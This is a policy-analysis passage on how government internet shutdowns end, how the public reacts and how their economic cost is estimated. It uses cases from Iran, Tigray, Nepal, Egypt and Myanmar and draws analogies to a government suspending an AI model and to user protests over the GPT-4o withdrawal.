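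No single reason for the decision is certain. The Washington Examiner described the decision partly as a sign that the government was growing more confident of its survival, and also pointed to the damage the blackout had done to trade. A presidential deputy defended the decision by publishing a poll in which only 8.2 per cent of respondents wanted to keep the restrictions. He published it two days after the vote, so it may not have influenced the result.

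The restoration was incomplete. By 28 May, international traffic had reached about 60 per cent of its early January level. A measure based on network capacity showed a recovery of 86 per cent, higher because many devices were connected but could send and receive very little. Filterwatch thinks the authorities may have designed the system to look open to outside monitors while they kept it slow. In August, Gooya News' *اختلال گسترده اینترنت؛ «باز چه خوابی برای ما دیده‌اند؟»* (2026) carried messages from users who could barely connect, one of whom said only Internet Pro customers could connect, at ten times the cost.

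Iran's case is hard to reduce to a single duration. The two blackouts lasted 19 and 87 days, but 138 days passed from the start of the first to the end of the second. The Internet Society's August report still listed the January shutdown as ongoing, although Cloudflare and Filterwatch had both measured a partial return of internet access in May.

### Tigray, 2020 to 2023, and again in 2026

Phone and internet services in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, went down in November 2020, when war began between the federal government and the region's leaders. OpenGlobalRights' *Weaponizing internet shutdowns to evade accountability for rights violations* identifies the state's central control of the national telecoms network as one of the things that made such cuts possible. Tigray remained largely offline for about 819 days, by the Internet Society's count.

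The Ethiopian government and Tigrayan leaders signed a truce in Pretoria on 2 November 2022. The government agreed to restore basic services, and the Tigrayans agreed to disarm. Technicians reconnected towns in stages over the following months, and internet access returned in early 2023. Of the cases here, this one comes closest to the bargaining prediction, since the return of services was a term of a written agreement. But the parties were negotiating over a war, and the shutdown was a small part of it.

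The blackout returned when war resumed in September 2026. On 25 September the monitoring group NetBlocks confirmed a disruption in northern Ethiopia that matched reports of a telecoms cut in Tigray, according to Polity's *Internet disruption seen in war-hit northern Ethiopia, web monitor says* (2026). The Citizen's *Heavy fighting, internet disruption as Ethiopia conflict rages* (2026) reported that people there hurried to buy SIM cards from other companies after the main provider went offline.

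Some long shutdowns have no clear end. In Myanmar's Sagaing region, the junta has cut internet and phone connections since late 2021, with service returning for a few hours every few days, according to an Access Now statement in Scoop's *Internet Shutdowns Hide Atrocities*. CircleID's *Access Now Documents Years-Long Internet Shutdowns Across Conflict Regions* reports that damaged equipment and continuing controls can keep people offline even after a shutdown is officially declared over.

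### Four kinds of ending

Most endings fit one of four types, although some cases belong partly to two.

In some shutdowns, the authorities decide in advance when access will return. Exam shutdowns are the clearest example, since each ends when the exam does. A planned end provides almost no evidence about whether the government could have withstood pressure, because nobody has much time to apply any.

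Some shutdowns have no public end date, and the authorities restore access once they have what they wanted. Tanzania's blackout probably ended this way. Belarus disrupted several platforms from the day before its January 2025 presidential election and lifted the restrictions only after officials had declared Aleksandr Lukashenko the winner.

**Retreat under pressure.** The government gives up before it has achieved its purpose, as Nepal's did in 2025 and Egypt's did in 2011, when it restored access while the protests were still going on. Afghanistan's national blackout also appears to belong here, though the pressure came from ministers. Mauritius is a clearer case because the government had announced an end date. It ordered a block on social media on 1 November 2024, ahead of an election, that was meant to last until 11 November. It lifted the order the next day after a public outcry. Internet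 Society was among those calling for it to stop, according to Internet Society's *Will Election-related Internet Shutdowns Continue in 2025?*

Courts have ended some shutdowns by ruling against them while they were still in force. In January 2019, Zimbabwe's High Court found that the minister who had ordered a shutdown had no legal power to do so, and operators restored full service. Sudan's generals were less willing to comply after their coup in October 2021. A court ordered the telecoms companies to reconnect their customers, but mobile internet returned only after a judge ordered the arrest of the companies' chief executives.

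The end of Iran's second blackout could count as a retreat if the government was responding mainly to economic damage, or as a purpose achieved if it was responding mainly to the end of the fighting. The Tigray case is similarly mixed, because the government made a concession by restoring services but also got the other side's promise to disarm.

### What court rulings have changed

Courts more often rule after a shutdown has ended, or set rules without ordering anyone to restore access. The Indian Supreme Court did the latter in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, a case about Jammu and Kashmir, where the government had cut phone and internet services in August 2019 as it revoked the region's autonomy.

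In January 2020 the court held that the constitution protects free speech and trade conducted over the internet, and that any restriction must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. It ruled that the suspension rules then in force did not allow indefinite shutdowns. It also required the authorities to review their orders regularly and to publish them so that people could challenge them. But the court did not declare a right to internet access itself, and it left the authorities to review the existing restrictions.

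Within about two weeks the government had restored slow 2G mobile data, at first only for 301 approved websites, but it kept high-speed service off. When campaigners returned to the Supreme Court in May 2020, the judges referred the matter to a committee of senior officials. High-speed service came back across the region in February 2021, 13 months after the original ruling and about 550 days after the first cut. The Internet Society calls this the longest shutdown recorded in a democracy.

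State governments also neglected the duty to publish their shutdown orders. Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian campaign group, found in 2023 that 18 states had shut down the internet in the three years after the ruling and that 11 of them had not published their orders. India's total number of shutdowns in 2025 was its lowest since 2017, so practice may have changed somewhat. The ruling has at least given lawyers a standard to cite against each new order.

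Togo cut internet access during protests in September 2017. Amnesty International's Togo branch and other applicants sued, and the ECOWAS Court, a regional court for West African states, ruled in their favour in June 2020, long after the shutdown had ended. The court held that internet access is not strictly a fundamental right, but that the law must protect it in the same way because it supports freedom of expression. Togo had no national law authorising the cut. The court awarded each applicant two million CFA francs, roughly $3,500, and ordered the state to prevent a repetition and pass laws that protect free expression.

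Despite the court's ruling, Togo restricted the internet again in the summer of 2025, blocking several platforms and slowing access for more than two months during new protests. The court has no police to enforce its judgments and relies on governments to comply. Its president has said that governments carry out only about 30 per cent of all its decisions. In 2025 the court also ruled that earlier shutdowns in Senegal had been unlawful. Rosson and Anthonio describe that case as the fourth on shutdowns it had heard since 2020.

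Rulings like these can make later shutdowns legally and politically riskier for governments, but they come too late to shorten the one in dispute. Courts may also oppose restoring access, as in Iran, where the administrative court tried to suspend the body that had voted to restore it. In each of these cases, the outcome depended largely on whether the government, or the companies that ran the network, had a reason to obey the judges.

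### How often governments retreat

Clear reversals seem to be rare, but nobody has a reliable rate. Neither the Internet Society nor Access Now publishes a breakdown of shutdowns by the reason they ended.

In 2025, the governments of Nepal and Afghanistan both appear to have backed down from shutdowns. South Sudan's regulator ordered a block of at least 30 days on Facebook and TikTok but lifted it within a week. TikTok's suspension in the United States ended after 14 hours, when Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement of the law behind it. These four, the best-known cases, amount to just over 1 per cent of the 313 shutdowns that Access Now recorded that year. The true share of shutdowns that ended in retreat is probably higher, because many local shutdowns end without anyone recording why.

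Rosson and Anthonio say campaigners have compelled governments to "reverse, end, or provide explanations for shutdown orders". These are very different results, since a government can explain a shutdown without shortening it. Access Now organises many of these campaigns, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

The share still seems small. The Internet Society's Pulse tracker recorded 59 exam shutdowns in 2025, all of which end on schedule. It listed only 96 shutdowns of all kinds between January 2025 and early 2026, so planned endings probably made up more than half of its recent cases. Many of the longest shutdowns have not ended.

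A shutdown's length doesn't indicate whether the government backed down. The Republic of Congo's election shutdown and Afghanistan's national blackout each lasted about two days, but only the Afghan one seems to have ended because ministers overrode their leader.

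## How the public reacts when access is cut

Shutdowns vary in how much protest they provoke. In September 2025 Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms, which seems to have brought people onto the streets, and the prime minister resigned within a week. Studies of other shutdowns find weaker and less consistent effects on protest, and in surveys many people accept shutdowns if officials give a reason for them.

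### Nepal, September 2025

The order enforced a 2023 directive that required social media companies to register with Nepal's communications ministry. Nearly two years later, most of the large foreign platforms had not registered. On 28 August 2025, according to the Internet Society, the ministry ordered a block on any that remained unregistered at midnight on 4 September. Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube, X and Signal missed the deadline. TikTok and Viber had registered and stayed available, so people could still share videos and send messages.

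On 8 September young people calling themselves "Gen Z" marched towards parliament in Kathmandu. They wanted an end to both corruption and the ban, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Nepal* (2026). Police opened fire. Nineteen demonstrators died that day, 17 in Kathmandu and two in Jhapa district, according to Poudel's *Leaked Gen Z revolt probe report holds Oli, Lekhak liable to prosecution* (2026). The government withdrew the ban overnight.

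The violence worsened on 9 September, when Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned and crowds burned parliament, the Supreme Court and Singha Durbar, the main government complex. Poudel counts 77 deaths over the two days, while Nepal News counts 76, with 22 on the first day and 54 on the second. Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, became interim prime minister on 12 September.

Most of the deaths and destruction came after the ban was lifted, which suggests that the ban was not the main grievance. By then the protesters were also angry about the police killings, and their older complaints remained. Human Rights Watch's *Nepal* (2026) describes economic opportunities so scarce that many people have to look for work abroad. The ban probably explains why the protest happened that week, and it may have drawn in people who would not have marched about corruption alone, but the shootings better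 explain why the march became a revolt.

Two official inquiries disagree about the rest. A commission under the retired judge Gauri Bahadur Karki recommended prosecuting Oli and his home minister for criminal negligence, but it hardly examined the second day. Nepal's National Human Rights Commission called that day's arson organised crime. It also asked why one group of organisers had arranged ambulances for a peaceful protest at which they expected fewer than a thousand people. Sharma (2026), in *Nepal’s Gen-Z Protest and Violence*, finds the human rights commission more credible, and notes that it wanted Karki himself investigated for his social media posts during the unrest. A member of Karki's commission told Poudel's newspaper that the commission had found no evidence of the alleged organised infiltration. It is therefore unclear how much of the second day's violence came from spontaneous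 anger.

Nepal shows that a block can set off a crisis when many people already want the government out. It is weaker evidence of how people would react to losing an AI service. Many Nepalis work abroad, and their families probably relied on WhatsApp and Messenger to keep in touch with them. Losing a chatbot would not cut families off from each other.

### Egypt's 2011 blackout

In the early hours of 28 January 2011, Hosni Mubarak's government cut Egypt's internet and mobile phone service. Protests had started three days earlier, and organisers had called for much larger ones that day. The crowds grew and spread, and Mubarak resigned two weeks later.

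The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued that the blackout made the unrest worse. According to a CBS News account of his work, people who had taken no interest in the protests noticed when their phones stopped working, and those who wanted news or were worried about relatives had to go outside to find out more. *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness* (Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo, 2020) reports that he also argued that people on the edges of the movement began leading protests in new neighbourhoods and cities, and eventually overwhelmed the security forces.

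Hassanpour supported this with a mathematical model, which Slee (2011) outlined when an early version of the paper appeared. In the model, each person in a network has a threshold, which is the amount of protest there must be among their contacts before they join in. A few people have a threshold of zero and will protest even if nobody else does.

Suppose that someone will join once half their contacts are protesting. They have 20 contacts online, and three of them are protesting:

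3 / 20 = 15 per cent

They stay at home. After a blackout they can speak only to five neighbours. If the three protesters are among those neighbours, the share becomes:

3 / 5 = 60 per cent

They now join. But if the three protesters live across the city, the share falls to zero and the blackout works as the government hoped. The model therefore explains how a blackout could spread protest, but it doesn't imply that most blackouts will.

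Egypt is also a single case. The crowds would probably have grown on 28 January even without the shutdown, because organisers had planned a mass protest for that day. The government presumably cut access because it expected that protest.

### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

It is hard to tell from most research whether shutdowns affect protest, because governments cut access when unrest has started or when they expect it to start. Shutdowns and protests would therefore occur together even if shutdowns made no difference.

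Suppose officials cut access in the ten districts of a state where they most expect trouble, and those districts then average five riots each while the others average one. The shutdowns may have caused some of the extra riots, or the officials may have correctly predicted where riots would happen. Researchers can also overestimate how well shutdowns reduce protest. If the police impose a curfew and arrest protest leaders on the day of a shutdown, protests may fall because of the arrests, and a researcher could wrongly credit the shutdown.

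In India, officials seem to choose their targets. In *Strategic disruptions*, Miner (2025) found that shutdowns mostly occurred in areas where the ruling party had less support. They tended to follow violence by the opposition and precede an escalation in military violence. An increase in violence after an Indian shutdown may therefore reflect a conflict that was already getting worse.

The best-known Indian study, *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019), found that shutdowns had a much stronger association with violent protest than with peaceful protest. Shutdowns sometimes disrupted peaceful protest, but very inconsistently. Rydzak argues that people who cannot communicate turn to violence because a riot takes much less coordination than a peaceful march. This explanation is plausible, but Miner's results suggest that at least part of the association comes from where and when officials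 order shutdowns.

### What newer studies find

Rydzak and colleagues looked at daily counts of demonstrations and riots in African countries that cut access between January 2017 and May 2019. They saw no strong effect in either direction. Where protests were already well under way, they usually continued at about the same level or increased. During a social media shutdown in Ethiopia in December 2017, for example, peaceful demonstrations were as widespread on one day midway through as at their peak before the shutdown.

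Sudan blocked social media for 68 days from December 2018. Facebook's share of social media page views there fell from about 56 per cent to under 10 per cent, but the protests went on. The Sudanese Professionals Association, a group of 17 unions, helped coordinate them, and the army removed President Omar al-Bashir in April 2019. Rydzak and colleagues were not trying to prove cause and effect. They chose cases in which people were already protesting, so their results cannot show what a shutdown does in a calm country.

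*Pulling the rug out from under the feet*, by Schwarz and Paula, examines full internet shutdowns in Africa between 2016 and 2023. They found that shutdowns had little effect on ongoing protests but seemed to stop protests from starting in new places. Their explanation is that established protests have local organisers who can manage without the internet, while new ones do not. These findings are nearly the opposite of what Hassanpour believed happened in Egypt. Bangladesh's 2024 uprising had elements of both. *Internet blackouts and digital authoritarianism* (2025) describes how coordination stalled during the shutdown and protesters mobilised again afterwards.

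The most convincing causal evidence comes from Myanmar, where the junta blocked mobile data across the whole country six weeks after the coup of February 2021. In *Technology of liberation or control*, Fertig mapped mobile signal strength to estimate how many people in each township had been able to get online. Townships with little coverage lost almost no access in the shutdown, so Fertig could compare how much protest changed there and in townships with good coverage, which lost a lot (a difference-in-differences design). Because the order was nationwide, officials had not singled out the townships where they expected trouble.

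Protests fell by about 25 per cent overall, and daily Facebook posts fell by more than half. For every additional 10,000 connected people in a township, the shutdown reduced protests by a further 8 to 9 per cent. It had no measurable effect on armed clashes or attacks on civilians. Later shutdowns did not reduce protests. By then the authorities were arresting people for what they posted, and Fertig thinks users had stopped discussing politics online.

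The method assumes that protest would have followed the same trend in connected and unconnected townships if the internet had stayed on. That may not be true, because the best-connected places were probably towns, where soldiers may have cracked down hardest. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that shutdowns generally provoke protest.

All these studies concern services that people use to organise. The Myanmar shutdown probably reduced protest because it made coordination harder. Suspending a chatbot would leave messaging apps and social media running, so people angry about the order could still organise a demonstration. An AI suspension would therefore do less to prevent protest than a blackout, although people may also have less reason to protest.

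Uganda's tax on social media is a closer comparison in this respect because it made the services more expensive without removing them. *Taxing dissent* (2019) found that the tax reduced use but could make collective action more likely, partly because the repression was so visible. The study covers only the short term.

### Whether people blame the government

People can blame a government for an internet outage only if they know it was responsible. Strauch tested whether they do, using Afrobarometer surveys of public opinion in African countries. Some outages happened during a survey, so Strauch could compare people who answered before an outage with similar people who answered after it. Strauch expected those who had lost access to rate their leaders lower, but found that they did not hold the government accountable.

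Many of Strauch's respondents may not have known that the outage was deliberate. Rosson and Anthonio report that, outside India, the authorities publicly acknowledged only 33 per cent of shutdowns during protests and political instability in 2025. Strauch's sample also shrinks from 953 respondents in the first ten days after an outage to 187 in days 21 to 30, so the study provides less evidence about anger that builds slowly.

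A government would find it harder to avoid blame for suspending an AI service. Nepal's government announced its ban in advance, and Anthropic told customers on the first evening that they had lost Fable 5 because of a US directive. Strauch's result probably applies better to a regulator that quietly asks app stores to remove a chatbot.

### Who supports shutdowns

Support for shutdowns depends heavily on how the question is worded. In 2019, after Sri Lanka blocked social media following the Easter Sunday bombings, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 19,823 people in 27 countries (*Social Media Ban*, 2019). Sixty per cent agreed that temporarily cutting off social media in a crisis was acceptable to stop false information, but 62 per cent agreed that it was unacceptable because many people rely on these platforms for news.

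The same people answered both questions, so some of them must have agreed with both statements. The minimum share is:

60 + 62 − 100 = 22 per cent

In India, 88 per cent of respondents agreed that a cut was acceptable and 61 per cent agreed that it was unacceptable, so at least 49 per cent agreed with both. Some of this overlap comes from people's tendency to agree with whatever a pollster reads out. But it also suggests that many had no settled view and that a government with a good reason could persuade them, at least at first.

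Support was lower among people with more education. Only about half of respondents trusted their government to decide when a shutdown was appropriate. Some evidently approved of bans without expecting them to work, as 71 per cent thought bans would never be effective because there were so many ways around them.

Ipsos asked people to imagine a ban. Garimella, Karekurve-Ramachandra and Collis, in *Personal Experience and Public Support for Internet Shutdowns in Rural India*, tested how support for shutdowns changes when people actually go without the internet. In August 2024 they paid 246 villagers in Uttar Pradesh 1,000 rupees (about $12) each to give up mobile internet for 48 hours. Surveyors set a data limit on each phone and asked the same questions before and after.

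The researchers expected support for shutdowns to fall, because other studies had found that people turn against policies such as water cuts and road tolls once they bear the cost themselves. Instead, support rose slightly:

| View of government shutdowns | Before | After 48 hours offline |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 83.7% | 87.4% |
| Neutral | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Oppose | 10.6% | 8.1% |

The overall change in support for shutdowns was too small to be statistically significant. Party loyalty seemed to matter more than inconvenience. Among supporters of the ruling BJP, support for shutdowns rose by 12 percentage points, compared with one point among everyone else. Even people who disliked the two days offline did not turn against shutdowns. Many participants said they had caught up on work or spent time with their families. Some trusted the government to have a good reason, and one said that if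 it banned the internet, "that must be for our benefit only."

Support did fall by about three points when the purpose of the shutdown was to stop exam cheating, and by almost five when it concerned elections. The researchers suggest that participants could imagine being affected themselves in these situations.

The study has serious weaknesses. It had no control group, and 93 per cent of participants were men. Only about one in ten of the people the researchers approached agreed to take part, and those who did relied less on the internet than most. The people who refused, often because they needed the internet for payments or work, would have been the most likely to withdraw their support. The participants also knew they would be back online in two days.

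### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

The closest thing to a test of how people react to losing an AI model came from a company's decision. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which most ChatGPT users had been talking to, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that the backlash was severe enough for OpenAI to restore the model temporarily for paying users. In early 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o in February. The protests resumed, but OpenAI went ahead with the withdrawal.

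Some users had become attached to the model. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares comments by Japanese and English speakers, quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning" and asked to have the old model back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of emotional attachment in 402 of them, or 27 per cent. About 6 per cent of the posts expressed both attachment and dependence on the model for practical tasks. One user described losing the model without notice as "a huge blow to business."

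Researchers disagree about how to interpret the protest. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* treats it as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* gives more weight to users who had spent months fitting the model into their work before it was removed. Many users also objected to having no say in the removal. The same complaint could apply to a government order, which also takes away users' choice of model.

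The movement lasted long enough for people to organise. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,400 posts by theme. About 11 per cent discussed collective action, and another 10 per cent discussed users' rights and AI governance. Posts about people's experiences with the model and their trust in OpenAI made up 30 per cent.

These figures don't measure how common the attachment was. People who post under a protest hashtag already object to the change, and one person can post hundreds of times. But the case shows that a committed minority can post a large volume of complaints within days, even when the company offers a newer model as a replacement.

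It is less clear that the same minority could sway a government. Users could threaten to cancel their OpenAI subscriptions. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 drew petitions and open letters, but users had no such leverage over the Commerce Department. Even against OpenAI, the protest succeeded only the first time. The second withdrawal came with notice and after users had had six months to get used to GPT-5, which may have weakened the protest.

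### Whether support in polls survives a loss

In a YouGov survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, 71 per cent said they wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, including majorities in both parties. Anthropic (2026) published the survey on 12 June 2026, the day of the order against Fable 5.

Support for slowing AI down was weaker. When asked to choose the three measures that would best ensure AI benefits humanity, 27 per cent of respondents included slowing development for safety, while 47 per cent included legal liability for AI companies. In the poll mentioned earlier, half of US adults said development should be paused. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a person can agree with a pause and still rank other measures higher.

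Anthropic also asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. Among the 56 per cent who worried about becoming dependent on AI, roughly a fifth expected significant disruption. Among the other 44 per cent, about a third did. Together these figures imply that about a quarter of Americans expected to be significantly disrupted:

(0.56 × 1/5) + (0.44 × 1/3) ≈ 0.26

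The share has probably grown since then, as more people have started using AI at work. But the question was about losing all AI at once, and losing a single model would disrupt far fewer people.

About 6 per cent of the sample used AI every day both at work and at home. These heaviest users supported government involvement about as much as everyone else, at 74 per cent, but were much less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. People seem able to favour regulation in general while opposing the kinds that would leave them worse off.

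Other polls suggest that opinion on specific measures is unsettled and partisan. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 adults, conducted during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. It found that 45 per cent opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply with the government and 35 per cent supported it. Most Republicans supported it and most Democrats opposed it. In that dispute the government wanted fewer limits on its use of AI, so the same people might answer differently about an order to switch off a dangerous model. But the partisan split resembles the one in Uttar Pradesh, where supporters of the governing party were the most willing to accept shutdowns.

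People's answers can also change when they hear a specific example. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults. They were sceptical about AI in war when asked about it in general terms, but more of them supported it after hearing how the US military had used AI to find targets in Iran. A government might likewise gain support for a suspension if it could describe a specific danger.

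None of these polls asked people whether they would accept losing an AI service they use. American support for banning TikTok fell between 2023 and 2025 as a ban became more likely, which suggests that approval in principle can weaken. The Indian experiment suggests the opposite, but its participants were light users who went without for only two days. If an AI service were suspended, most of the public would probably accept it at first, especially supporters of the governing party, while a minority of heavy users would object immediately.

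Opinion could change if the suspension went on. Several of the Indian villagers accepted a short shutdown in an emergency but not a permanent one. One said a permanent ban would change their mind because "it hampers our daily jobs."

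## What shutdowns cost and whether the cost makes governments relent

Estimates of what internet shutdowns cost differ by a factor of more than 200. In early 2026 the Internet Society put global GDP losses over the previous twelve months at about $83 million. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, an annual report from a VPN review website, put that year's losses at $19.7 billion. The collapse prediction assumes that a government gives in when the losses become too great, so both the size of the losses and who suffers them matter.

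### West's formula and the tools built on it

Before 2016 there was little to go on except an OECD estimate that Egypt's five-day blackout in 2011 had cost $90 million. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, then devised a method that many later estimates have followed. West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, applied it to 81 shutdowns in 19 countries. For a national shutdown, the formula is:

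cost = annual GDP × (days / 365) × digital share of GDP × 2.54

The digital share is the part of GDP that comes from the internet economy. West used consultants' estimates, which ranged from 1.5 per cent in Indonesia to 12.4 per cent in Britain. The factor of 2.54 accounts for knock-on losses. Earlier research had estimated that each internet job supports another 1.54 jobs elsewhere, so West added $1.54 for every dollar lost directly. West also multiplied by the share of the population affected if a shutdown covered only part of a country, and by the rate of mobile subscriptions if it covered only mobile internet.

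For a platform block, West replaces the digital share with 0.23 per cent. That is how much free services such as Google, Facebook, YouTube, WhatsApp and Wikipedia together added to US GDP, according to the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and JooHee Oh. In May 2016 a Brazilian judge blocked WhatsApp for a day. With Brazil's GDP at about $2.4 trillion, the formula gives:

$2.4 trillion × (1 / 365) × 0.0023 × 2.54 ≈ $38 million

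West estimated that the loss of WhatsApp cost Brazil $39 million, but he in effect priced it as if Brazilians had also lost Google, YouTube and Wikipedia. The same method would badly overstate the cost of suspending one AI model while its rivals kept running.

West called his totals conservative because they leave out lost tax revenue and damage to investors' confidence. But he also assumed that the whole digital economy stops during a shutdown and that none of the lost business comes back, although someone who can't order a coat during a shutdown may order it afterward. *Free Discontinuity Regression* (2023), which examines a twelve-hour exam shutdown in the Indian state of Rajasthan, objects that West's approach does not measure actual local effects.

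The monitoring group NetBlocks turned the method into an online calculator, the *Cost of Shutdown Tool* (COST), which combines West's formula with one from CIPESA, an African technology policy organisation. NetBlocks describes the results as "rough estimates". For G20 countries, the tool assumes that the digital share has grown by 10 per cent a year since the original figures, which would more than double it in eight years. NetBlocks' founder, Alp Toker, told Trudeau, of the magazine Index on Censorship, that he built the tool because "financial figures make authorities listen".

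Top10VPN runs each major shutdown through COST and adds up the results. Its annual totals vary from $4.0 billion in 2020 to $24.6 billion in 2022, mostly because of Russia, which accounted for $21.6 billion of the 2022 total and $11.9 billion of the 2025 total. Some of the inputs are guesses. In 2025 Russia let only about the first 16 kilobytes of many Western web pages load, and Top10VPN calls its $3.7 billion estimate for this restriction a high-level approximation.

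### The Internet Society's NetLoss model

The Internet Society released its own calculator, NetLoss, in 2023. Unlike West's formula, it was meant to take into account that the riots and wars that prompt shutdowns also damage the economy.

Internet Society (2025) describes a model with two stages. The first predicts shutdowns from elections, earlier shutdowns and the kind of conflict in the country at the time. The second estimates how GDP changes with the predicted shutdowns, after allowing for inflation, education and other differences between countries. The result is a coefficient for the effect of one day offline, which goes into this formula:

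loss = coefficient × 100 × (annual GDP / 365) × days × type share

The type share is the proportion of that year's shutdowns that were of the same type. For a ten-day national shutdown in India in 2021, the Internet Society's example gives:

0.0000085 × 100 × ($10.19 trillion / 365) × 10 × 0.35 ≈ $83 million

That is about 0.03 per cent of what India produces in ten days. It also happens to equal the Internet Society's estimate for all the world's shutdowns over twelve months, which suggests that one of the figures is wrong.

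The method works only if elections and earlier shutdowns affect the economy solely by making a new shutdown more likely. But an election can unsettle investors by itself, and last year's shutdown may have bankrupted firms that would otherwise still be in business. The type share is also odd, because the damage from a blackout shouldn't depend on how many platform blocks governments ordered that year.

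### Iran's blackout by both methods

The blackout that Iran began on 28 February 2026 shows how far apart the methods are. Factnameh (2026), in *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, took the IMF's estimate of Iran's GDP, $371.2 billion, and an official's estimate that the digital economy makes up 4 per cent of it:

($371.2 billion / 365) × 0.04 ≈ $41 million a day

This calculation uses West's formula without the multiplier. With the multiplier, the loss is $103 million a day. Over the 87-day blackout, the total is about $3.5 billion without the multiplier and $9 billion with it.

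The NetLoss formula gives a cost of about $0.3 million a day, using the same GDP and the numbers from the Indian example. The Internet Society's calculator gave $1 million a day, or $87 million for the whole blackout. The calculator uses GDP adjusted for local prices, which makes Iran's GDP several times larger.

Most of the gap comes from the share of a day's output that a day offline is taken to destroy. Factnameh assumes 4 per cent, while the NetLoss example implies 0.03 per cent. NetLoss estimates the damage from national economic statistics, in which a short shutdown barely registers and any sales that firms make up later cancel out the loss. West's approach counts all the digital sector's expected output as lost, including what it still produced during the shutdown. In Iran that output was not trivial, because domestic websites and payment services still worked on the national network.

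The estimates differ for Italy as well as Iran. The Internet Society has put the cost of a one-day shutdown in Italy at close to $5 million, while West's formula gives more than $500 million, using his figure of 3.5 per cent for Italy's digital share.

In June 2026 the Internet Society began removing NetLoss figures from its country pages. *Removing links to the NetLoss Calculator* (2026) explains that the calculator's results had become far lower than other estimates, and cites Iran, where media reports put the cost at $30 million to $40 million a day. The Internet Society's worldwide total of $83 million presumably came from the same calculator, so it is almost certainly too low. Top10VPN's estimates, which run to billions of dollars, may still be too high. Even without Russia, its total for 2025 is more than 90 times the Internet Society's.

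### The best estimates for Iran

Several estimates of what shutdowns cost Iran are similar. IntelliNews' *Iran's business leaders warn internet shutdowns costing up to $80mn a day* reports that Afshin Kolahi, who heads a commission of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, put direct losses at $30 million to $40 million a day, and at up to $80 million with indirect losses. The communications ministry's figure from January comes to $32 million to $38 million, depending on the exchange rate. ThePrint's *Iran’s 70-day internet blackout cripples businesses, threatens mass layoffs* (2026) cites totals for the first 70 days of $2.6 billion from NetBlocks and almost $2.5 billion from the Iranian newspaper Donya-e Eqtesad.

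These estimates agree, but they may share an assumption and therefore its error. NetBlocks and Factnameh both start from the size of the digital economy, and the ministry didn't publish its calculation. The figures are also easy to misreport. Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock* quotes Abbas Ashtiani, an official of the computer industry's guild, as putting all losses at $10 million to $15 million a day, while IntelliNews' *Iran's digital economy loses up to IRR7 quadrillion in 70 days* attributes a figure of $30 million to $35 million to him.

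The best available estimate of direct losses is $30 million to $40 million a day, which implies $2.6 billion to $3.5 billion over 87 days, or 0.7 to 0.9 per cent of a year's GDP. Indirect losses might double that, but Factnameh found no documented estimate of them, and nobody can cleanly separate them from the effects of the air strikes. For comparison, a Washington Examiner headline put the economic damage from the war at nearly $150 billion.

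January's blackout cost about the same per day. Simon Migliano, a privacy researcher who used COST, told Fox News (2026) that it was costing $37.4 million a day and had cost more than $780 million in all.

### Who pays and who is spared

The losses fall unevenly, which national totals don't show. Many Iranians sell through Instagram and Telegram because they can't afford to rent a shop. Al-Monitor's *Greetings after 88 days Iranians reconnect after long internet shutdown* (2026) quotes a programmer who said that many such sellers "lost everything" and would have to start again in debt. Iran's vice-president for women's affairs warned that women suffered most, because they are most of the self-employed people and small business owners who sell online.

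Larger employers lost business too. The owner of a Tehran clothing company with 50 to 60 staff said the blackout had closed 80 to 90 per cent of its marketing channels, and he blamed the job losses around him mainly on the "digital siege" rather than the bombs. An employee of a software firm described pay cuts, late wages and layoffs. University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever* points out that when the authorities block VPNs and encrypted connections, they can also break the payment systems, corporate email and extra login security checks that banks and other big companies use.

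The Iranian state protected some of these firms. After the January blackout, officials met digital business groups and planned the service that became Internet Pro. In April the Chamber of Commerce confirmed that 91,000 holders of its commercial cards would get invitations to register. The government's spokeswoman said the service would "prevent disruptions to economic activity". DW lists start-ups, technology companies and retailers among those eligible, though the software employee thought he was unlikely to qualify. The starting package cost about $11, but ThePrint reported that a SIM card for the service could cost about $100.

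Exemptions from shutdowns don't always have an economic purpose. Egypt left one internet provider, Noor, running for a time during its 2011 shutdown, and analysts supposed that the government was protecting the stock exchange, which used Noor. *Political and Economic Implications of Authoritarian Control of the Internet*, by Arnaudo, Alva and colleagues, reconstructs the events and concludes that this could not have been the reason.

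Some businesses even gain. Soroush Plus, an Iranian messaging app ultimately owned by the state broadcaster, added more than nine million users in the two months to the end of April. When Saudi Arabia blocked free calling apps in May 2016, local reports gave the telecom operators' lost revenue as the main reason. The political scientist Meicen Sun said in an interview quoted by Democracy Digest that restrictions on information "confer concrete benefits on certain economic sectors". A government may therefore face strong pressure to keep a block in place, even if the country as a whole loses.

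### Whether costlier shutdowns end sooner

No published study seems to have tested whether the cost of a shutdown makes governments relent. Political scientists have discussed a related idea, the "dictator's digital dilemma", since the late 2000s. According to *Political and Economic Tradeoffs*, rulers in the early models decide how much to restrict the internet by weighing the danger of leaving it open against the economic and political damage of closing it. Brookings' *The Dictators’ Digital Dilemma* used a database of incidents to examine when and why governments disconnect, which is a different question from how long they stay disconnected.

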